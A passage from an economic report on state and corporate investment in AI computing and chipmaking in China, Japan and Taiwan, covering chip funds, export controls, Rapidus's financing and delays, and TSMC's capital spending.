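| Data center plan in the June draft | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Five years | Mainly government bonds; not published |
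| NDRC estimate for the computing network | 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) | 2026–2030 | Mainly company investment |
| Industry ministry plan for information infrastructure | 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) | To 2030 | Telecom networks as well as computing |
| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) | Set up in 2024 | Shares in companies |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | Set up in 2025 | Shares in companies |
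| Further chip support | Up to 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) | Under discussion in late 2025 | Subsidies and other finance |
| Bank of China and partners | At least 300 billion yuan ($44 billion) | 2026–2030 | Loans, leasing, insurance and investment |

The industry ministry's figure, from the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026), also covers mobile and broadband networks. The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan probably includes some of the same data centers.

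The national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, buys shares in companies instead of giving them grants. If a toolmaker succeeds, the fund can sell its shares at a profit and invest the proceeds in another company, but the state loses what it paid if the toolmaker fails. The subsidy is therefore smaller than the fund's size and depends on how much less the fund earns than a private investor would demand for the same risk.

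The third chip fund's 344 billion yuan is the amount its shareholders agreed to put in, not the amount it has spent, and the fund can take years to choose companies to invest in. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and the big state banks own about a third. The chip fund is one of the two founding partners of the national AI fund, so adding the two funds' capital together counts some money twice.

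The further 500 billion yuan in support is less certain. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned to give chip companies up to that much. This would be larger than the third chip fund, and would cost the state more if it were mostly grants.

Cities use both forms, on a much smaller scale. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year for computing and AI, according to Lian (2026). Of that, 50 million yuan goes to vouchers that reduce what companies pay to rent computing. The city also has a 3 billion yuan fund to invest in the industry. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze River, offers computing subsidies and rebates on electricity bills. It also has a 2 billion yuan fund, which had already invested 1.085 billion yuan, mainly in power and computing facilities, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).

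Bank finance is much larger. 郭 (2026) reports in *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* that Bank of China and its partners plan to support at least 100 major AI computing centers. If all 300 billion yuan of this finance were loans at one percentage point below the market rate, the subsidy would be 3 billion yuan ($440 million) a year.

### Cheap electricity and buildings

Wind and solar power in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). At that price, electricity for a data center that draws 1 GW all year would cost about 3.1 billion yuan ($450 million). It would cost 2.2 billion yuan more at 0.60 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The region is also cold enough to cool servers with outside air for nearly ten months a year. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up there, with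 combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan.

Construction also appears to be cheap. Jinko Power has expressed interest in a 1 GW computing center in Zhongwei, in the northwest, that would cost about 24.5 billion yuan ($3.6 billion), according to Xinhua's *中 '육장망(六張網)' 건설 본격화* (2026). That is far below the $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt that S&P Global estimated in 2025, so the price almost certainly excludes most of the processors. It is also only about a third of the $9 billion to $11 billion that Cleanview considers typical for an empty American data center with a power connection. A single proposed project is weak evidence, but it supports Bloomberg's point that money buys more building in China than the same amount would in the United States.

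### What the companies spend

China Mobile invested 15.6 billion yuan ($2.3 billion) in its computing network in the first half of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. At that pace it would invest 156 billion yuan in five years, or about 8% of the 2 trillion yuan in the June draft. If state telecom companies are to run most of the network, they will have to spend much more, or other investors will have to pay for the equipment. China Mobile does plan to grow, and its AI data centers have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 GW, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Contracted scale is not the same as capacity in operation.

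The private internet companies spend more. Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan ($11.6 billion) in 2025, up only 3% and below its original target. Its president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of processors and said that for long periods the company had been unable to buy them. In the first quarter of 2026, spending rose to 31.9 billion yuan, 61% above the 2025 quarterly average.

Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($56 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about 160 billion yuan ($24 billion) in 2026, according to a Financial Times report from December 2025. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would together spend roughly 415 billion yuan ($61 billion) in a year if Alibaba spends evenly and Tencent keeps up its first-quarter pace. That is about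 a twelfth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend in 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance may have raised their plans since, but a normal revision would not close the gap.

The NDRC's estimate is much higher, at an average of 800 billion yuan ($118 billion) a year. It includes state companies, smaller computing firms and perhaps power and network equipment. Even so, it is about a sixth of the four American companies' spending in 2026.

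### From chipmaking machines to data centers

Tencent has difficulty buying processors partly because of export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI processors and the machines that make them. The controls limit Chinese data centers in four steps.

The first concerns lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on wafers. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength short enough to print fine patterns in a single pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China. Chinese fabs use older machines that need several passes to print the finest layers. Each pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which can ruin chips.

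China can make only a limited number of advanced processors. SMIC, its largest foundry, can make chips roughly equivalent to the 7-nanometer generation, which TSMC began mass-producing in 2018. SMIC's process takes more steps and probably wastes more chips, so it gets fewer good processors from the same amount of equipment. Each is also slower than a current Nvidia processor. Huawei cannot order from TSMC instead, because American rules cover foreign factories that use American technology.

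HBM is the next constraint. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea. Chinese memory makers are developing their own, but supply is still very limited. Huawei can finish only as many processors as its scarcer part allows. For example, if it had enough chips from SMIC for a million processors but HBM for only 600,000, it could finish 600,000.

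Data center operators must wait for processors, accept slower ones or buy more of them, which requires more buildings, cables and electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 processors could do about 1.7 times as many calculations as Nvidia's 72-processor system of the time, but drew about four times as much power. Cheap electricity in western China makes this approach affordable, but Huawei still needs enough chips and HBM to build the larger systems.

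### How many chips can China make?

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025 and expects about $12 billion in processor revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC's most advanced production lines were running at more than 93% of capacity in June, so it could not increase output much without new equipment. Several Chinese chip designers were competing for those lines.

By a rough estimate, the chips Huawei shipped in 2025 would account for less than half of the growth in China's AI computing capacity in the year to June 2026. Official figures put that capacity at 2,185 exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of calculations per second, at the end of June 2026. That was up 177% from a year earlier, an increase of about 1,400 EFLOPS. Huawei gives its 910C processor a speed of 0.0008 EFLOPS. If all the chips it shipped in 2025 were that fast, they would add about 650 EFLOPS.

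The two periods do not match exactly, and many of Huawei's chips were slower models, so most of the new capacity probably came from elsewhere, including other Chinese designers and Nvidia. Some Nvidia hardware may have arrived illegally. In May, Taiwan arrested suspected smugglers who investigators believed had sent Nvidia servers to Hong Kong through Japan, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. Taiwan was considering stricter controls that would make such exports themselves a crime.

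The industry ministry wants AI computing capacity to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030. This would require adding about 1,700 EFLOPS a year, about a fifth more than China added in the year to June. Providing all of that with chips as fast as the 910C would take about 2.1 million processors a year, 2.6 times Huawei's 2025 shipments. The target is therefore modest compared with China's recent growth, but demanding if nearly all the chips have to be Chinese.

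### Is the limit easing?

The growth in capacity is the best evidence that it is. China nearly tripled its AI computing in a year despite the controls. Tencent's higher spending in early 2026 suggests that the company could finally buy more hardware, although some of the increase may reflect higher prices. In May, nine Chinese AI chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren, Moore Threads and others passed a government security review, which allows their use in sensitive sectors. This gives buyers more suppliers to choose from but does not add to the foundry capacity those suppliers share.

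Washington has also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful processor, to approved Chinese customers, but no shipments had started by June. If H200s arrive in large numbers, private companies could train models on them and leave more Chinese chips for state projects. The imports would also take some sales from the Chinese designers that the government wants to support.

But in June 2026 Tang said that Tencent still did not have enough computing power and that the shortage was limiting the use of its AI models. Guangdong's November plan acknowledges a "generational gap" between Chinese and leading foreign chips and calls for work to narrow it. Chinese chip executives have estimated that the country is five to ten years behind in AI data center chips. The AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei hardware after officials encouraged it to, then went back to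 Nvidia.

Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that Chinese suppliers will meet about 76% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2030, in a market worth $67 billion. That would be about $51 billion in sales, more than four times Huawei's expected revenue in 2026. The national share would still be below the state network's 80% quota. The network could meet its quota if it got Chinese chips first, but private companies would then have to rely more on imports.

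SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has warned that companies are rushing to build data centers that may stand idle, and compared this to building highways before there is traffic. Idle data centers and a processor shortage can exist together, since a data center in the wrong place or full of weak chips is of little use to a company training a large model. Local governments that want to show progress can put up buildings much faster than SMIC can add advanced production, so China may have gigawatts of data center space before it has the processors to fill it.

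## Japan: public money to rebuild chipmaking

Japan plans to provide more than 10 trillion yen (about $63 billion at 160 yen to the dollar) in public support for chips and AI by the end of fiscal 2030. South Korea's $880 billion is 14 times as large, but companies are to pay nearly all of it, while Japan's figure covers only state grants, investments and guarantees. The biggest recipient is Rapidus, founded in 2022 to make some of the world's most advanced chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. The state has supplied about 94% of Rapidus's funding so far. On 3 December 2026, Rapidus postponed its chips for AI data centers to fiscal 2028 (April 2028 to March 2029) or later.

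### Why the government is paying

Japan's share of the world chip market has fallen from about half to less than 10%, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026). METI blames trade disputes with the United States, an insistence on all-Japanese technology and slow adoption of digital services. Japan still makes many of the machines and materials that chip factories use, but it has gained little from the growth in advanced processors and memory.

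The government wants a secure supply of chips for cars, medical equipment and other products, and for Japan to make the most advanced chips again. It also expects new fabs to bring regional investment, mainly to Hokkaido and to Kumamoto in the southwest. The chip industry group JEITA, in *国際競争力強化を実現するための半導体戦略* (2026), credits TSMC's arrival in Kumamoto with a large economic effect, though its members have an interest in more subsidies.

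METI's main target is to raise sales of chips made in Japan from about 5 trillion yen in 2020 to 15 trillion in 2030 and 40 trillion in 2040. Sales are a poor measure of progress during a memory shortage. Micron and Japan's Kioxia both make memory in Japan, so higher prices bring the target closer even if neither makes more chips. The 2030 target of 15 trillion yen ($94 billion) is also only about 5% of the $1.8 trillion in worldwide 2026 sales that WSTS forecast in December, so Japan could reach it and still lose market share.

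### How the 10 trillion yen divides

The cabinet approved the support framework on 22 November 2024. About 6 trillion yen is for grants and research contracts, and more than 4 trillion is for financial support, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act for Partially Amending the Act on Facilitation of Information Processing*. The act lets the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) buy shares in a maker of advanced chips, supply it with buildings or equipment, and guarantee its debts. IPA can also guarantee loans to cloud companies that buy large AI servers.

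The program needs large sums early, so the government can issue temporary "bridging" bonds and repay them from a special account that holds state investments. Other money comes from an energy account and from earlier, unspent METI funds. This spares the government an immediate tax increase but leaves those accounts with less for other purposes.

The government hopes its support will lead to more than 50 trillion yen ($313 billion) of public and private investment over ten years. The Japan Times (2024) also reports an expected "ripple effect" of about 160 trillion yen. This is an estimate of the wider economic activity that would follow from chip production, so it is not comparable with an investment total.

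METI's budget table shows how much of the framework the government had funded by April 2026.

| Budget | Trillion yen | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, extra budget | 1.46 | Chip and AI research 0.99, fab subsidies 0.47 |
| Fiscal 2025, regular budget | 0.33 | Research 0.16, Rapidus shares 0.10 |
| Fiscal 2025, extra budget | 0.25 | Research 0.15, shared facilities for chip design and production 0.10 |
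| Fiscal 2026, regular budget | 1.24 | Research 0.67, an AI model for robots 0.39, Rapidus shares 0.15 |
| Total | 3.29 | |

Only 0.25 trillion yen of this is for buying shares, and the table lists no guarantees. The government has therefore funded about half of the planned grants and research contracts but has barely begun the financial support. Nearly a quarter of the money also counts toward Japan's program for cutting carbon emissions, partly because more efficient chips and AI models use less energy.

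Japan allocated about 5.7 trillion yen to reviving its chip industry between 2021 and November 2025, according to Invezz's *Japan strengthens AI and semiconductor push with extra budget plan* (2025). About 3.9 trillion yen of that came before the framework.

### What changed in 2026

The fiscal 2026 budget nearly quadrupled regular funding for chips and AI. Earlier governments had relied on extra budgets passed partway through the year, which companies could not count on. A company that needs several years to build a fab can plan more easily around regular funding, though parliament still has to approve it every year.

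METI's request for fiscal 2027 is much larger, at 7.8 trillion yen, including 2 trillion for AI, chips and robots, according to The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). The request grew partly because a new procedure lets ministries submit all their requests at once without a ceiling. If parliament approved the full 2 trillion yen, and most of it went to grants and research contracts under the framework, one year's spending would use about two-thirds of the money left for them. The government would then probably have to raise the framework's total before 2030.

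Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's growth strategy, published in July, has a far larger headline figure of 370 trillion yen ($2.3 trillion) in public and private investment by fiscal 2040. That total covers 17 industries, so it is a poor guide to AI spending. In October the government designated the five years from fiscal 2027 as a period of concentrated investment, as Global Times reported in *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026).

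### Rapidus: the money

Rapidus wants to make 2-nanometer chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. "2-nanometer" names a generation of chips, not the size of any one part. TSMC started mass-producing this generation at the end of 2025. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and Kioxia, founded Rapidus but put in only 7.3 billion yen ($46 million) between them. In February 2026, 32 companies put in another 167.6 billion yen.

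The state has provided far more. In April METI approved another 631.5 billion yen for research, bringing research support to 2.354 trillion yen, according to Arab News. The government also bought 100 billion yen of shares in February and 150 billion yen in June. The table compares these amounts with the financing plan in METI's *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*.

| Source of money | Trillion yen by June 2026 | Still to come under the plan |
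|---|---|---|
| State research contracts | 2.35 | About 0.3 in fiscal 2027 |
| State share purchases | 0.25 | Undecided |
| Private share purchases | 0.17 | About 0.8 |
| Private loans, with help from state guarantees | None listed | At least 2 |
| Total | 2.78 | At least 3.1 |

Rapidus expects to need about 2.6 trillion yen for research and 1.6 trillion for production equipment for the 2-nanometer generation. Government contracts cover essentially all of the research. For production, Rapidus has raised about 425 billion yen by selling shares, which leaves a gap of nearly 1.2 trillion yen ($7 billion). It also plans to spend at least 3 trillion yen on later generations, beginning with 1.4 nanometers. Even if it raises everything in the table, it will need about 1.3 trillion yen more from chip sales or further state support.

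The guarantees could become the state's largest new risk. If the government guaranteed 2 trillion yen of loans in full and Rapidus failed, the state could lose up to 4.9 trillion yen ($31 billion), including its research spending and shares. Private shareholders would lose about 1 trillion yen.

South Korea can leave the cost of building fabs to companies because Samsung and SK Hynix earn enough from memory to cover it. No Japanese chipmaker earns enough to finance a leading-edge fab from its profits. Toyota and SoftBank could afford to invest much more in Rapidus than they have, but chipmaking is not their main business, and Rapidus is an unproven company and a large risk. Their caution is a reason for the state to pay, since the fab would not exist otherwise, but it is also a warning that the fab may fail.

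### Who controls Rapidus?

The state owns about 59% of Rapidus's share capital but took only 11.5% of the votes in February, because most of its shares carry no vote. The government wanted managers to decide as quickly as they would at a private company. It can convert its non-voting shares into voting shares if Rapidus is close to insolvency, loses its top managers for a long period or commits fraud. Officials said conversion would give the state up to 60% of the votes after the June investment, according to Adnkronos' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*.

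The government also has a "golden share" in Rapidus, which lets it veto major decisions on grounds such as national security. It could, for example, block a foreign takeover. Japan has therefore kept more control over Rapidus than the United States has over Intel, where the government's stake is passive.

### From a working transistor to a working chip

Rapidus developed its process with the American company IBM and has to take it from the laboratory to a factory that makes millions of chips with few defects.

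| Step | Planned date | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First working 2-nanometer transistor at Chitose | 2025 | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Early design kit for customers | Fiscal 2025 | Released in December 2025 |
| Full design kits | Fiscal 2026 | High-performance version delayed |
| Mass production | October 2027 to March 2028 | Standard chips on the original schedule; AI chips in fiscal 2028 or later |
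| Positive operating cash flow | About fiscal 2029 | Target set before the delay |
| Stock market listing | About fiscal 2031 | Target set before the delay |

A design kit contains the rules and measurements engineers need to design chips for a particular fab. Rapidus had planned to offer two kits in fiscal 2026, a standard one for products such as cars and robots and a high-performance one for AI data centers. Rapidus says the high-performance kit needs more work because potential customers now want more from AI chips.

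Rapidus may have a more basic problem with SRAM, the small, very fast memory inside a processor that keeps data next to the circuits that use it. In November, people familiar with the project said that the company could not yet make usable SRAM, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). An advanced processor has hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, and each cell needs several well-matched transistors, so making a few working transistors is far from making a working chip. The sources said Rapidus had needed stable SRAM production by the summer of 2026 to stay on schedule.

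Rapidus's explanation and the SRAM report could both be true. Nikkei, as cited by Global Times, reported in December that work on the memory cells was well behind, a milder description than November's. But processors for cars and robots need SRAM too. If the cells still don't work, the standard chips could also miss their 2027 date.

The government's reviews gave the public little warning of this. In April, METI's outside experts judged Rapidus's progress good enough to approve the 631.5 billion yen. Their findings on transistor performance and yield (the share of chips that work) remain confidential to protect Rapidus from competitors, so taxpayers cannot tell whether the experts missed the problem, thought it was manageable or were assessing other milestones.

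### The search for customers

By April 2026 Rapidus was talking to more than 60 companies, and talks with about ten had reached rough price estimates, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). In July the company still had no customer committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, had predicted that customers would make announcements in the second half of the year. He said most potential customers were foreign and many wanted chips for AI, high-performance computing or robots. The December delay affects the AI customers most.

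Rapidus hopes to win designers of custom chips who would pay for faster delivery, rather than compete with TSMC on volume. Many fabs process wafers in batches at some steps, but Rapidus will process them one at a time throughout. This should give engineers more data on each wafer and let them correct faults sooner. However, the whole process is late, which makes the method harder to sell.

The government is also trying to create demand at home. It supports chip design projects at Fujitsu and IBM Japan, which could lead to orders for Rapidus. But Fujitsu's next server processor uses a 2-nanometer chip that the American company Broadcom began shipping in February 2026, more than a year before Rapidus plans to start production.

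### Is Rapidus a good bet?

The best argument for Rapidus is that it would give Japan a backup supply of advanced processors. Most of the world's supply comes from Taiwan, and a war or blockade there would hurt Japanese industries that use them. Rapidus would also give chip designers an alternative when TSMC is fully booked, as its 2-nanometer lines reportedly are for 2026. Rapidus estimated in 2025 that world supply of these chips would fall 10% to 30% short of demand in 2030.

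That estimate comes from a company whose business depends on the shortage, and competitors are responding to the same demand. Taiwanese media reported plans for three more 2-nanometer TSMC fabs, and METI notes that Samsung may expand its Texas plant if it finds enough customers. TSMC also plans to start making more advanced chips before Rapidus delivers its first AI chips. 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026) attributes much of the industry's skepticism to the decades TSMC has spent improving its processes.

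A fab is also worth little as insurance if it cannot produce in volume during a crisis. A small fab with a low yield could supply the armed forces and a few important industries, but it could not replace Taiwanese supply for the whole economy. Japan would gain engineers and experience even if the fab failed commercially, though 4.9 trillion yen would be a very high price for them.

The government can limit its losses by releasing money in stages. It has put off decisions on much of its later support until fiscal 2027 and 2028, when it should know whether the chips work and who will buy them. But ministers have called Rapidus a national project that "must succeed", so a threat to cut off funding is less believable. It would be sensible for the government to require working SRAM and at least one firm volume order before guaranteeing loans. Private lenders would probably want the same before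 lending without a guarantee.

### Kumamoto and Hiroshima

Japan has taken less risk in its subsidies to established foreign chipmakers. METI can pay up to half the cost of an advanced fab. By September 2025 it had budgeted about 2.2 trillion yen for such subsidies and approved six plans, according to METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025). The first was for TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, which can receive up to 476 billion yen ($3 billion). In 2024 METI offered up to 732 billion yen for a second TSMC plant there.

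TSMC's two plants together could receive about 1.2 trillion yen, less than half of what the state has committed to Rapidus. TSMC learned the hardest parts of chipmaking years ago and already has customers, so Japan is mainly paying it to build there. The first plant, which TSMC built unusually fast, makes older types of chips that Japanese car and electronics companies use in large numbers. The plant does more for everyday supply than a 2-nanometer fab would, but TSMC keeps control of the technology.

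METI subsidizes Micron's DRAM production in Hiroshima. It approved a grant of about 46.5 billion yen ($290 million) in September 2022 and has offered larger ones since. Micron competes directly with Samsung and SK Hynix, and the memory shortage has made all three very profitable. Micron could now pay for a new fab itself, so a further grant would mostly affect which country Micron builds in. In return for the subsidies, companies must report on their progress every year until an agreed period of production ends.

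### AI models, computing and robots

The framework has no data center program on the scale of South Korea's 550 trillion won. METI's GENIAC program subsidizes computing for Japanese developers of AI models. More than 300 people gained experience building models in its first round, according to METI's *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の現状と今後* (2025). That was a useful start, but it does not show that the models can compete with the best foreign ones.

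The fiscal 2026 budget added 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion) for a Japanese foundation model that can work with several kinds of data and serve as a base for robots and other physical AI. That is slightly more than the 3.1 trillion won ($2 billion) that South Korea's 2027 budget bill allocates to physical AI. In March 2026, AI minister Kimi Onoda told the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) that the government intended to invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI in the near future.

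The government thinks Japan has a better chance of competing in robots than in general chatbots. The Cabinet Office and METI argue in *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026) that developers can no longer gain an advantage just by training larger models on web data, and that they increasingly need data from factories, hospitals and building sites. Japanese manufacturers have much of this data and long experience controlling machines. But they would have to share the data with model developers, and many treat production data as a trade secret.

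Robots could also support the chip program because they need processors, sensors and control chips. Japan already makes many of the sensors and control chips. METI wants designers to develop chips around what a robot or car needs. If this works, Rapidus could find buyers in Japan for its standard 2-nanometer chips. But robot makers can also buy processors from TSMC, and will have little reason to wait for Rapidus unless it offers a better price, faster delivery or a safer supply.

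## Taiwan: growth paid for by TSMC

TSMC, the world's largest foundry, expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. The Taiwanese government's main AI program is far smaller, at a little over NT$130 billion ($4.1 billion at NT$31.8 to the dollar) across four years. Unlike Rapidus in Japan, TSMC can pay for its fabs from existing chip sales. Shortages of electricity, land and engineers could hold it back in Taiwan.

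### One company's budget

TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in July; the earlier range was $52 billion to $56 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In October it kept the new budget but raised its sales growth forecast to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC's quarterly results and forecast imply revenue of about $176 billion for the year, so capital spending would be about 35% of revenue. The share was around 30% over the previous three years, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

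TSMC has given no figure for 2027, saying only that spending from 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than in the previous three years. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027 and UBS $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026).

TSMC's board approved $146.6 billion in four decisions in 2026, the last for $40.9 billion on 10 November (EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026)). An approval lets managers order machines and start buildings, and the company pays for many of these in later years. The approvals are therefore good evidence that spending will rise, but adding them to the yearly budget would count the same plants twice.

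TSMC's 2026 budget covers its spending worldwide. The company plans 13 plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad, so about 70% of the planned plants are in Taiwan. If spending followed the number of plants, $42 billion to $45 billion of the budget would go to Taiwan. The true amount may be lower, because American plants cost more to build. Spending of $42 billion would equal about 5% of Taiwan's yearly economic output and nearly six times the government's entire 2027 technology budget. TSMC dominates investment in chips and AI, though housing, roads and other industries make up most investment in the wider economy.

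### What it is building

Between 70% and 80% of TSMC's 2026 budget is for the most advanced processes. About 10% is for specialty chips, and the remaining 10% to 20% is for advanced packaging, testing and the masks that carry circuit patterns.

| Place in Taiwan | Product | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | 2-nanometer chips | In mass production since late 2025; yearly capacity to more than double in 2027 |
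| Tainan, first new fab | 3-nanometer chips | Production from the first half of 2027 |
| Tainan, second new fab | 3-nanometer chips | Added in October 2026; production from the first half of 2028 |
| Site not given | 1.4-nanometer chips | Trial production in 2027, mass production in 2028 |

The two Tainan fabs are a change of policy for TSMC, which normally stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target and then invests in the next. It is now building more 3-nanometer fabs because it expects demand for those chips to last for years, and it is converting older 5-nanometer machines to make them.

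Packaging capacity is also short, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the shortage was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed a competing packaging technology, EMIB-T, because customers who use it can still buy their wafers from TSMC.

### Chip orders and memory prices

In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's operations brought in about NT$920 billion ($29 billion) in cash. The company spent NT$443 billion on plants and equipment and NT$156 billion on dividends, which left about NT$320 billion. At the end of September it held NT$4 trillion ($126 billion) in cash and securities, enough for two years of spending at the 2026 rate. UBS forecasts spending of $90 billion in 2027, or about NT$715 billion a quarter, which is still less than operations brought in during the third quarter of 2026.

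Samsung and SK Hynix also have plenty of cash in 2026, but theirs comes mostly from the jump in memory prices. TSMC's revenue has grown much more slowly than DRAM revenue. Its third-quarter revenue rose 41% in dollars from a year earlier, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). Wei told investors he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), compared with about 67% at TSMC. But he said customers could not survive if TSMC suddenly charged four or five times as much.

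TSMC's customers also can't switch suppliers as easily as memory buyers can. A designer works with TSMC for years to fit a chip to one of its manufacturing processes and would struggle to move it to another foundry, while a buyer of ordinary DRAM can switch between Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The difference mattered in the last downturn, in 2023. TSMC's revenue fell about 9% in dollars and the company remained very profitable, while SK Hynix's revenue fell by more than a quarter and it made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won.

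That makes TSMC a safer source of money for a long building program, though it is more exposed to AI than it was in 2023. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, brought in 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. Customers can still cut their orders, and their forecasts may be too optimistic. "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth," Wei said of the demand figures customers give him. TSMC therefore checks construction and power supply at American data centers to make sure its chips will not sit in storage.

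In July, Wei said TSMC did not finance its customers' customers, but by November the company had approved investments of up to $500 million each in the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (Chen, 2026, *TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI*). Together these are less than 2% of TSMC's 2026 capital budget, so they have little effect on its finances.

### What the government wants

Taiwan wants other countries to keep depending on it for advanced chips. TSMC produces more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers, according to techsoda. Many Taiwanese believe this dependence gives the United States and others a strong reason to help protect the island from China. But it also gives those countries a reason to build their own fabs, as the United States and Japan are doing.

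The government's other aim is to build AI industries beyond manufacturing. Jan Fang-guan, deputy head of the National Development Council, Taiwan's economic planning agency, says the country is still weak in AI models, skilled workers and commercial services. *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略* (王, 2026) describes a seminar where he set out the plan. About 20% of manufacturers use AI, and the government wants 50% by 2028. It is supporting a language model for Taiwanese banks, along with research into robots, quantum computers and silicon photonics, which moves data between chips with light instead of electricity.

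Taiwan's recent growth makes this second aim more pressing. In February the council forecast economic growth of 4.11% for 2026 (Taiwan Today, 2026). By the end of October, the government's forecast was 11.06%. In November the European Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan urged the government to spread the gains from AI to more industries, partly to protect the economy if the boom turns out to be a bubble (鉅亨網's *AI新十大建設*).

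### Public money and output targets

The Ten New AI Infrastructure Projects are the main program for these aims. The government hopes they will generate NT$15 trillion in economic value by 2040, the target behind the headline of Reuters' *Taiwan plans AI projects to boost economy by $510 billion* (2025). That is about 115 times what the government plans to spend on the projects over four years.

| Item | Amount | Period | What it measures |
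|---|---|---|---|
| Ten New AI projects | Over NT$130 billion ($4.1 billion) | Four years | Planned public spending |
| Ten New AI projects | NT$40.6 billion ($1.3 billion) | 2027 | Cabinet's budget |
| Chip innovation program | NT$20.7 billion ($650 million) | 2027 | Cabinet's budget |
| AI and chip cluster in southern Taiwan | NT$8.4 billion ($260 million) | 2027 | Cabinet's budget |
| All civilian technology | NT$182.3 billion ($5.7 billion) | 2027 | Cabinet's budget, including the chip program and southern cluster |
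| Ten New AI projects | NT$15 trillion ($470 billion) | By 2040 | Target for economic output |

台灣大紀元's *AI新十大建設4年投入逾1300億* reports the four-year total given by Premier Cho Jung-tai, and DIGITIMES's *Taiwan lifts 2027 tech budget, studies new TTA site in BSTP* gives the 2027 amount for the same projects. Jan says the projects bring together existing AI policies, so not all of the money is new. The other 2027 figures are from 張 (2026), *【1823億主權AI】政院預算新高，中小賣家戰略*.

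The chip innovation program supports chip design, research and training. The government planned to spend NT$300 billion on it between 2024 and 2033, an average of NT$30 billion a year, so the 2027 budget is below that average.

Parliament, where opposition parties hold a majority, may also change these amounts. It passed the 2026 budget only in August, after a record delay, and cut it by NT$48 billion, according to Focus Taiwan. The 2027 budget went to committee at the end of October.

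Tax credits are probably worth more to TSMC than the chip program. A 2023 law lets large chip companies deduct 25% of their research spending and 5% of the cost of advanced machines from their tax bills, up to a limit. If TSMC bought $30 billion of qualifying machines for Taiwan in a year, the 5% credit would be worth $1.5 billion, more than twice the chip program's 2027 budget. The American credit is 35%, seven times as high. Taiwan can offer less because TSMC already has its engineers, suppliers and lowest costs there.

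Public computing is a smaller effort. The government opened a cloud computing center in Tainan in December 2025. NCHC's *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects* (2025) presents it as a way for Taiwan to develop AI on its own machines. The government wants public computing capacity to rise from 124 petaflops to 449 by 2028. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. These figures may use the more exact arithmetic common in supercomputer rankings, so they may not be directly comparable with China's.

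State investment in young AI companies is smaller still. One National Development Fund program put NT$61 million ($1.9 million) into three companies in its first eight months, and other programs had invested NT$2.4 billion ($76 million) in 129 companies, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange. These sums can help start-ups but are too small to create a second industry near the size of chipmaking.

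### Electricity after nuclear power

TSMC (2026) told investors in January that its first concern about power was Taiwan's electricity supply. The company used about 8% of the island's electricity in 2023. EUV lithography machines use a lot of power, so demand will grow as TSMC opens more advanced fabs.

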